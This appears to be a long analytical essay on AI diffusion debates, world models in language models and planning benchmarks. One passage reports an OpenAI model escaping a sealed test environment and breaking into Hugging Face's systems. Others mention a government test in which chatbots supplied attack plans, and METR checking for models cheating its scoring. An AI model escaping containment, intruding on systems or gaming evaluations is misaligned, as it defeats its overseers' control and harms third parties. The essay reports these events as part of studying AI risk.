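A better method doesn't automatically produce a better product. In May 2026 Google said a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out in the newsletter that shares the essay's title that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, and that Google hadn't released the prompt, the code or the logs. They accepted that agents can now work for very long periods without getting stuck. But nobody outside Google could tell how much human work went into the prompt, or whether the same set-up would work on other software.

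People can also ignore a good product. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion piece from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor note that hardly anyone was using reasoning models nearly a year after their release. Use rose dramatically once ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically. The example shows that adoption can lag behind capability, but also that a single design change can remove most of the barrier. Adaptation is usually harder. Air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

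### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the word "intelligence". In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes on his blog, they split it into capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is its ability to change its environment. An AI system might design a better power station than any engineer could, but it would still need land, money, a permit and a construction crew, and people control all of these.

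They conclude that people and organisations can stay in control as more human work becomes directing and checking AI. The distinction also explains why the 2025 essay barely discusses recursive self-improvement, which surprised Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*. According to the guide, many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

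Narayanan and Kapoor back this up by predicting that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander replied that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think humans are close to the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends on tools more than biology, and that AI is one of those tools. This is reasonable, but the more AI the human team uses, the less we can learn about human ability by comparing the team with AI alone.

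The distinction between capability and power is sound, but a capable system can gain power. Companies give useful systems more access, and a system that is good at finding software flaws might gain access that nobody meant to give it.

### What changed in 2026

In November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor founded a non-profit research group, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), with Rishi Bommasani. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe advanced AI as transformative. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They also say they take recursive self-improvement seriously and plan to test for it regularly. A year earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had written that the field was "nowhere close" to it.

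They don't accept that AI can already do AI research. They see a growing gap between tasks that a program can check and open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote. Owen (2026) also reports in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the early evidence points to "no".

Rapid progress in capability does little to weaken the thesis. The 2025 guide already said that effects would be gradual even if capabilities advanced rapidly, and that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of the thesis. It even said that many readers saw the thesis as "almost tautological". Because news about models can't count against the thesis, it is hard to test, and evidence against it would have to come from how quickly jobs, output and institutions change.

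Kapoor and colleagues' example of medicine shows most clearly why they still expect institutions to set the pace. Many people who expect superintelligence predict that it will rapidly cure nearly all diseases. A common reply is that clinical trials take years, however quickly AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but they think the next question should be how to make trials faster.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight years to test. If AI made discovery instant, the whole process would still take eight years and would be only 1.5 times as fast. Halving the testing time as well would make it three times as fast. In general, if a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the overall speed-up is

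1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

and it can never exceed 1/(1 − *p*), no matter how good the AI is. The formula supports Kapoor and colleagues only if *p* stays well below 1. One of the reforms they mention is testing drugs by computer simulation, which would need regulators to change their rules but would also need much better simulations. Better AI might supply those, so capability could loosen some of the bottlenecks it runs into.

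Sarma and colleagues describe a broader version of this objection. Highly capable systems might adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that delay their own adoption, in which case electricity would be a poor guide to AI. The strength of this objection depends heavily on continual learning. A company has to reorganise its work around today's models partly because they can't learn its habits, as with the bookkeeper whose fifty corrections have no lasting effect. A model that learned like a new employee would need much less reorganisation, but it would still need permits and face opposition from people whose jobs it threatened.

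### Evidence on adoption and productivity

The newest evidence shows rapid change in some places, but not yet a transformed economy. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a December paper for the Carnegie Endowment, concludes that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is moving faster than the ability to guard against the risks. This is a problem for anyone who expects institutional caution to allow more time to prepare. If caution slowed adoption most where mistakes do serious harm, power grids and water systems should be among the last places to rely on AI.

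In November 2026 METR estimated how much AI had sped up progress at Anthropic. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's finding that the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help, with substantial uncertainty. Without that help, the pace would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one instead of twice as fast. Anthropic commissioned the study and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

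Benchmark scores measure progress in methods, the first of the four stages, so their rate of improvement can double while the rest of the economy changes slowly. But some organisations can adapt quickly. By May, Anthropic was saying that Claude had written 80% of the code it merged into its products and systems. AI companies can probably adapt most easily, since their staff understand the tools and much of their work is software.

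Economy-wide figures looked ordinary in spring 2026. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose argument Kapoor and Narayanan summarised in May, pointed to average GDP growth and unemployment below 5%. Employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. These figures predate the autumn's models, and an unemployment rate can miss jobs that companies decide not to create.

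In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI coding tools and some without. The tools made them 19% slower, although they believed they had been 20% faster. METR's later estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI speeds up progress, but it covers a whole laboratory and has no randomised control group. The 2025 trial is weak evidence about current tools, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

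Earlier studies covered even weaker systems. In a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work than those without it on tasks within the model's abilities, but substantially worse work on tasks beyond them. Researchers tracking the Danish labour market found minimal effects from AI up to early 2024.

Both sides expect AI to have small effects on the whole economy at first. Electricity took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity. Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve. Companies first spend time and money on training and reorganisation, and the returns come later. Ordinary growth figures in 2026 are therefore consistent with either a slow transformation or the early stage of a fast one.

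### Harm that need not wait for adoption

The most serious objection is that a criminal can use a model without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) cites a recent test by the US Government Accountability Office, in which investigators pretended to be planning a bombing and an attack on the power grid. Four leading chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, gave them workable plans for both, each in under 12 hours. A plan is far from an attack, but the investigators faced none of the barriers that slow adoption by a hospital or a bank.

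Kapoor and Narayanan accept the point. In their May 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they explain that their argument from slow diffusion is about jobs and the economy. Their argument about misuse rests on the balance between offence and defence, meaning whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence comes from computer security. Fuzzers are programs that bombard software with unusual inputs to find flaws. For years they have done this at a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were rough. In the early days of the internet, a 15-year-old could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. The comparison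 with fuzzers is also limited, because a skilled person has to turn the flaw a fuzzer finds into an attack, whereas an AI agent might both find the flaw and exploit it.

Harm could also come from a system inside a laboratory. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a sealed-off cybersecurity test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Williams (2026), in *We Are Catastrophically Underreacting to Artificial Intelligence*, notes that no human was directing the model. The incident is hard to reconcile with the 2025 guide's claim that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". One could count a test as deployment, but then deployment can happen before there is a product, and the slow stages that follow offer no protection.

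The incident also counts against the guide's claim that controlling AI without first aligning its goals with ours "doesn't even seem particularly hard". By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues were recommending a broad set of defences, including alignment. Sarma and colleagues add that if capabilities advance quickly inside laboratories while adoption stays slow, outsiders might see very little until a company releases something.

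### Resilience as a policy

Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to both kinds of harm is resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. A hospital with well-defended computers is safer whether the attacker is a criminal with a chatbot, a criminal without one or an escaped model. In the May 2026 essay they propose these measures:

- **Computer security:** AI-assisted tests of the defences of schools, hospitals, power grids, small businesses and government offices, along with rewards for people who report flaws in more than just tech companies' products.
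- **Biology:** better screening of orders for synthetic biological material, tracking of access to dangerous materials, AI assessments of new compounds, and trials in which trusted experts try to make something dangerous with AI's help.
- **Government:** funding, early-warning systems and faster sharing of information with the organisations that need to protect themselves.

They prefer this to restricting which models companies can release. Controls on nuclear weapons have worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no equivalent obstacle for AI, because the main techniques are public and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best. They accept that a few months' delay could help defenders prepare, but a longer delay would require licences for capable models and limits on publishing them. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal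 scholars discuss new work, notes that their case doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

*AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience.

The timing is harder to solve. Kapoor and Narayanan think institutions change too slowly for AI to transform the economy soon, yet their safety policy needs thousands of schools, hospitals and agencies to improve their defences in the months before dangerous capabilities spread. They acknowledge this weakness, describing the US government as bad at this kind of work and its record on resilience as underwhelming. They warn that if the government doesn't improve, policymakers will resort to the drastic controls that Kapoor and Narayanan oppose.

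## Whether language models contain models of the world

How long institutions have to prepare depends partly on what today's models can already do. Researchers can test LeCun's claim that language models lack a world model. The most careful experiments used small or older networks, which researchers could train from scratch or inspect internally. Evidence about the largest models comes mostly from their behaviour, which now includes controlling robots.

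### What would count as evidence

As a neural network runs, its layers pass along numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to read a fact about the world from these numbers, such as which squares of a board are occupied. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the activations carry that information. But the network may not use it, and a complex probe may have computed the answer itself.

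Researchers therefore also edit the activations until the probe decodes a different board, and check whether the network's next move fits the new board. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, warn that this can become circular, because assuming that an agent adapts consistently to such edits comes close to assuming that it already has a causal world model. They also distinguish a record of the current state, such as a photograph of a chessboard, from a model that predicts what an action will do.

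A stricter test is whether the network stays consistent on tasks outside its training. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show why this matters with a variant of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, still picks a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

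### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares and flip any enemy discs they trap in a line. The network received each game only as a list of squares, such as A4 or H6, with no rules, no picture of the board and no hint about which squares were neighbours.

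One version trained on about 110,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The random-move version's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, against 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorization can't explain this, because when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, the error rate on those games was still only 0.02%.

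A two-layer probe could then recover the board from the activations, misclassifying as few as 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. The error rate of a simpler linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, never fell below 20%. The two-layer probe may therefore have been computing the board state itself, rather than finding it already represented in the network.

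*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed this doubt. Earlier probes had tested for black and white discs, but the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" classified 99.6% of squares correctly.

Edits to the activations also had the expected effect. Li and colleagues edited them to change one square at a time in 1,000 positions. This reduced the average number of errors in the network's list of legal moves, judged against the correct list for the changed board, from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single set of numbers to the activations at each layer.

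This is strong evidence that the network tracks the board and uses it to choose moves, but weaker evidence that it has a single, tidy model of the game. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game, the network often works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it finishes working out the board, presumably by a shortcut. Editing its representation of the board still changed its late moves, so it seems to use both the shortcut and the board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis that describes Othello-GPT's workings as a "bag of heuristics", meaning a large collection of separate rules of thumb.

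Their own experiments support the same conclusion. They trained networks to predict Othello moves, then adapted them to new tasks that depended only on the board, so two sequences of moves leading to the same board should get the same answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for this consistency, no better than an untrained one (0.71). When the researchers adapted one network to reproduce the whole board, it often got some squares wrong. The faulty board frequently had the same legal moves as the true one, so the network had learned only as much of the board as it needed to predict moves.

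What Othello-GPT learns also depends on how varied its training games are. In the 2024 study, the version trained on random games treated different sequences of moves that led to the same board alike, and it kept making legal moves when the researchers substituted other moves for its own. The version trained on championship games failed both tests. Those games are less varied because good players don't reach most of the possible positions.

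Othello-GPT has only eight layers. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them encoded the layout of the board. This extends the result to larger networks, but they too were trained specially on a game whose rules are perfectly known.

### Places and dates in Llama 2

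Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the real world in Llama 2, Meta's 2023 family of language models trained on two trillion tokens. They fed in place names and used linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They used the same method to predict the dates of songs, films, books, news headlines and historical figures' deaths. The table shows R², the share of variation the probe explained on names it hadn't trained on.

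| Names | Number | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 2, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

However, the geography could come from the probe rather than the model. If the activations encoded only which country a place was in, a probe could learn where each country lies and put every town at its country's centre. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left a country out of the probe's training. They measured the error for each place as the share of places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself, so guessing scores 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to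 0.16. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. For a missing New York borough, the error was 0.43, little better than guessing.

They also found single neurons that tracked location or date. They gave the smallest Llama 2 model a sentence about a famous song, film or book that stopped just after the "19" of its release year, and fixed one neuron at various values. This alone changed the decade the model predicted, so the model uses some of this information.

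Gurnee and Tegmark describe these maps as only ingredients of a world model, because they contain nothing about how the world changes. The maps also have little bearing on LeCun's argument, which concerns things nobody writes down, such as what happens to a full glass when someone tilts the tray, whereas people write constantly about where cities are and when films came out.

### Taxi routes in New York

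A 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues is the best-known evidence against world models in language models. It used the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and a street map with 4,580 intersections. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and the sequence of directions between them, such as north or north-west. The researchers made 2.9 million examples with the shortest route, 31 million with the shortest route after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic, and 91 million with random routes. They trained separate transformers on each set. The best had 89 million parameters for the shortest routes and 1.5 billion for each of the other two sets.

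By the usual measures, the networks had learned the city's street map. Nearly all their turns were legal, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route network were the shortest possible. The researchers then tested consistency by comparing two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. A network with an accurate map should allow the same next turns after either route. The researchers also tested detours by replacing some of the networks' turns with random legal ones.

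| Training routes | Current intersection decoded | Consistency score (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 52% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 97% |

When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-route network's output, the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they instead added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network made them, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional errors couldn't account for the network's map.

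Yet the network with that garbled map handled detours well. *World Modeling in Transformers*, a September 2026 reply, offers a possible explanation. It argues that a map reconstructed from a network's output can't show whether the network's internal map is faulty or whether that map is sound but the network mistakes its location or chooses the wrong turn. The reply recommends studying these processes separately instead of searching for one self-contained world model in one layer.

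Some of the failures may also come from the networks' design. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers substantially improved performance on the taxi task, while widening each layer hardly helped. The network trained on shortest routes had only 12 layers, which could partly explain its poor results. But the other two networks already had 48, so a lack of depth can't explain all the failures.

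The study also tested large language models of the time on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to fix the answer. When two different sets of clues leave the same seatings possible, a consistent solver accepts the same further clues after either set. GPT-4 scored only 0.21 out of 1 on this kind of consistency. GPT-4 predates reasoning models, so this result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

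### Planets without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of the planets decades before Isaac Newton explained their motion. In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that learns to make such predictions also learns something like Newton's law of gravitation.

They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. It predicted them almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

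To find out what law the network was implicitly using, the researchers trained it to predict the strength of the force in a larger set of systems. They then ran a program that searches for the formula that best fits the network's predictions. Newton's law says that force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

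Missing information about the planets' masses can't explain the network's failure on our own solar system. A planet's mass barely affects its orbit around a much heavier star, so the network may have had no way to learn it, but the researchers scaled the forces along each orbit, which removes the effect of mass. The formula was also wrong when they tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths together reveal both masses.

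A more serious limitation is that the training didn't require the network to learn about forces, since a network can predict an orbit by fitting an ellipse, as Kepler did. The result therefore shows that a network can predict extremely well without finding the law behind what it predicts. This counts against the view that next-token prediction automatically produces understanding. The same problem could affect LeCun's JEPA, which also learns by prediction.

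The network had also trained only on coordinates. A current language model has trained on many thousands of statements of Newton's law and can write a program that applies it. It is an open question whether such a model would use the law unprompted on a problem that didn't look like physics homework.

### A theorem about capable agents

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any agent able to pursue a wide enough range of goals must represent its surroundings internally. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent could behave intelligently without an internal one, by sensing and reacting.

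Their main theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and with rules that don't change over time. The agent can observe the state completely and has at least two possible actions. Its goals are sequences of up to *n* steps, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer, and to choose well it must in effect compare the two options' chances of success. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

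Let *P* be the true probability that a given action leads from one state to another. Richens and colleagues give a procedure that works out an estimate, *P̂*, from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

A simplified example shows how choices can reveal a probability. Suppose a robot has a switch that works on 70% of presses. It is offered two goals for 100 presses, to have the switch work at most *k* times or to have it work more than *k* times, and its first move commits it to one of them. An ideal robot chooses "more than *k*" whenever *k* is below 70 and "at most *k*" otherwise. By varying *k*, an observer can infer the 70% success rate without looking inside the robot.

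The bound gets tighter as goals get longer. If *P* is 0.5, a perfect agent that handles 51 steps gives an estimate within 0.1 of the true value. An agent with a failure rate of 90% gives the same accuracy if it can attempt goals of 501 steps, so even an unreliable agent must encode a good deal about its environment if its tasks are long enough. But for a rare event with a *P* of 0.001, the estimate from the perfect agent with 51 steps could be off by up to 0.006, six times the true value. An agent could therefore be very capable and still have a poor model of rare accidents.

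The theorem also does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be perfect at one-step goals without its choices revealing anything about the environment's probabilities.

They tested the idea on a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still recovered the environment fairly accurately on average. The error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, as the theorem would suggest. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't observe everything.

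None of this proves that a language model has a world model. The theorem applies only to an agent that is already competent over the relevant goals, and someone has to establish that competence by testing. Success at programming would be evidence of a model of how software behaves, but not of how physical objects such as crockery behave. The theorem also does not establish what form the model takes or whether the agent uses it for planning. A large collection of heuristics could satisfy it if the resulting choices were good enough.

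The theorem supports LeCun's view that a general agent needs a world model, and Richens and colleagues see it as a reason to build one in explicitly. But it holds whatever the agent's design and training. If a language model becomes competent at varied, many-step physical tasks, the theorem gives good reason to think that it has acquired a model of them, whether or not it uses JEPA.

### Language models in control of robots

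Recent tests give some idea of how close language models are to that kind of competence. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) tested how well models could control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice attempts per task, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of the 100 episodes.

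The scenes were new, so the model couldn't just replay a sequence of movements from training. But a simulator leaves out much of what makes physical work hard, such as worn grippers and slippery cloth.

Scores are lower in tests on real machines, but they are rising quickly. The robotics company XDOF tests two-armed robots on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier valid attempts. It also did better at pulling a towel to bring a distant toy within reach, and at tilting a tray so that a ball rolled into a bowl. These last two tasks are close to what LeCun says language models can't do, because the robot has to move one thing to move another.

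Specialised systems no longer have a clear lead. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026) ranks language models first and second among robot policies, the programs that choose a robot's movements, ahead of every design made specifically for robots. The leading policy now succeeds at least four times out of five on 43% of tasks across five benchmarks, up from 25% three months earlier. But Playground notes that robots are still slow and that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

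In another simulated test in October, four leading models beat specialised policies at following instructions and at spatial understanding, but all four lost to a specialised policy at manipulation such as opening doors and pouring, as 新智元 reported in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. In one trial a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. Once the researchers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. The model could evidently carry out the movement, and its training text must have mentioned pot handles many times, but it failed to connect the two without help. That failure fits LeCun's account better than the headline scores do.

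The results also depend on how a model is connected to the robot. In tests that predate GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained. Some of the physical skill in the second setup belongs to the controller. Speed is another obstacle, and *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology website, points out that slow reasoning and internet delays leave long gaps between commands.

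Feedback makes these results harder to interpret. A robot that takes a new picture after every movement can correct its course without predicting very far ahead, and Richens and colleagues showed that an agent needs no world model to succeed at purely short-sighted goals. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Kai Williams (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took five iterations to paint a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. That may be closer to trial and error than to foresight. Unfolding a T-shirt is better evidence, since an early mistake can make the later steps impossible.

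Together, the robot tests refute the strong claim that a language model can't control its physical surroundings without an architecture like LeCun's. The weaker claim, that language models are much worse at handling objects than text, could still be true. The tests also can't show that training on text alone is enough, since these models train on images too.

### Gemini Robotics and Genie 3

Google DeepMind starts from a general model but adds training for robots. Many humanoid robots use an embodied reasoning model to plan the task and a vision-language-action model to turn the plan into low-level commands (SiliconANGLE, *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots*, 2026). Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, stress that the reasoning model has to time its decisions to keep up with events around the robot.

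Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, can control a humanoid robot from its feet to its fingertips and adapt to a new machine within hours. It was still slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. In November, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 and said a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success in a proof of concept.

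That reliability is impressive, but the household chores LeCun has in mind vary more than work on a production line, where much the same parts appear in much the same places all day. Gemini Robotics was also trained for robots, so it isn't evidence of what a language model learns by itself. It is mainly relevant to LeCun's forecast that useful robots will need a different kind of architecture, because developers are so far making progress by extending the one they have.

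Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, is further from a language model. It generates a scene from a written description and produces new frames as a person moves through it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers now apply the term "world model" to video generators and learned simulators as well as to models that predict the results of actions. Genie 3 is arguably all three, since its next frames depend on what the user does.

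Genie 3 bears on LeCun's claim that predicting pixels is a dead end, though not on what language models contain. It shows that a network can predict pixels well enough to keep a scene coherent while somebody explores it. It doesn't show that the physics is right, since the orbit network made nearly perfect predictions even though the forces they implied were absurd. The video generator Cosmos also performed poorly against V-JEPA 2, which suggests that predicting pixels is a computationally inefficient way to plan. A more demanding test would be to train a robot entirely inside a simulator like Genie 3 and then put it to work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

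## Whether language models can plan and finish long, open-ended work

Writing software or closing a company's accounts takes many steps in a sensible order. For several years, some of the best evidence that language models couldn't plan such work came from puzzles about toy blocks. Newer models do far better on puzzles like these, and the dispute is now about whether they can do jobs that take days and have no clear measure of success.

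### Stacking blocks under false names

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argued that language models only seem to plan. He thought they recall pieces of plans people have written and join them without checking that they fit. His group built PlanBench (2022) to test this. In its best-known puzzles, a model has to plan how to rearrange blocks into given stacks. It can pick up, put down, stack or unstack one block at a time, and each action has conditions, such as an empty hand. A program then runs the plan to check whether it works.

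In another version, the researchers kept the logic but changed the words, so that "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". Ordinary planning software solves both versions equally easily. But Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) that the largest Llama 3.1 model solved 62.6% of the ordinary puzzles and only 0.8% of the disguised ones. A model that was really planning shouldn't do so much worse when only the words change.

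They also tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones. Recall alone is unlikely to explain the second figure, but it is still far from reliable planning. The model solved about 24% of larger puzzles that needed at least 20 steps, and it usually failed to identify puzzles that had no solution.

Kambhampati's advice has held up better than his claim that language models can't plan. He recommended letting a model propose plans while separate software checks them and sends any errors back to the model. Coding agents now do much the same when they run tests on the code they write.

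Newer models can also solve many such puzzles without writing out any working. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra, when made to answer directly, came close to exhausting the set of test problems and did much better than earlier models on puzzles that need several reasoning steps in sequence. The paper puts its 50% time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, meaning that it had an even chance of solving problems that take people that long. Using data up to April 2026, the testers had expected models to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade.

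### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, revived the argument about planning. The researchers gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle and made each kind gradually harder. The models beat ordinary language models on puzzles of medium difficulty, but their success rate fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method barely helped.

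The most discussed puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare. A larger disk cannot go on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the *n* − 1 disks on top of it. If M(*n*) is the number of moves, then M(*n*) = 2M(*n* − 1) + 1. Since one disk takes one move, M(*n*) = 2^*n* − 1.

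The table shows how quickly this grows, assuming each move takes ten tokens to write. The last column gives the chance of a perfect answer for a model that gets 99.9% of moves right, if its errors are independent.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 10.5 million | practically zero |

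Apple's researchers limited models to 64,000 tokens, so no model could have written out the answer for 13 disks. Alex Lawsen made this objection in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply he wrote partly as a joke that contained errors of its own. He also showed that models could solve the 15-disk puzzle when allowed to write a short program that prints the moves.

The output limit doesn't explain all the failures, because the models were failing at about eight to ten disks, where the full answer would have fitted easily within the limit. But a low error rate on each move could explain much of that failure, and a person writing out the 1,023 moves for ten disks by hand would probably make a mistake too.

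Lawsen's other objection was more damaging. In another puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who can be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, no solution exists, yet Apple's researchers had counted the models' answers as failures. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), models still struggled with about eight disks, but easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed.

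Later that year, Meyerson and colleagues solved the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They asked a small language model for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among several answers. The researchers had supplied the strategy and divided up the work, so the result measures reliable execution. Apple's test also measures execution, because someone who knows the method has nothing left to plan. Most long jobs require the worker to find the method as well.

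### How to read a time horizon

METR measures time horizons on tasks much closer to such jobs, using a method explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the average time taken by those who succeed. Each model attempts every task six times, and METR checks for runs in which the model cheated the scoring.

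METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task. One way to write it is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *P* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes people, *h* is the 50% time horizon (the value of *t* at which *P* is one half), and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

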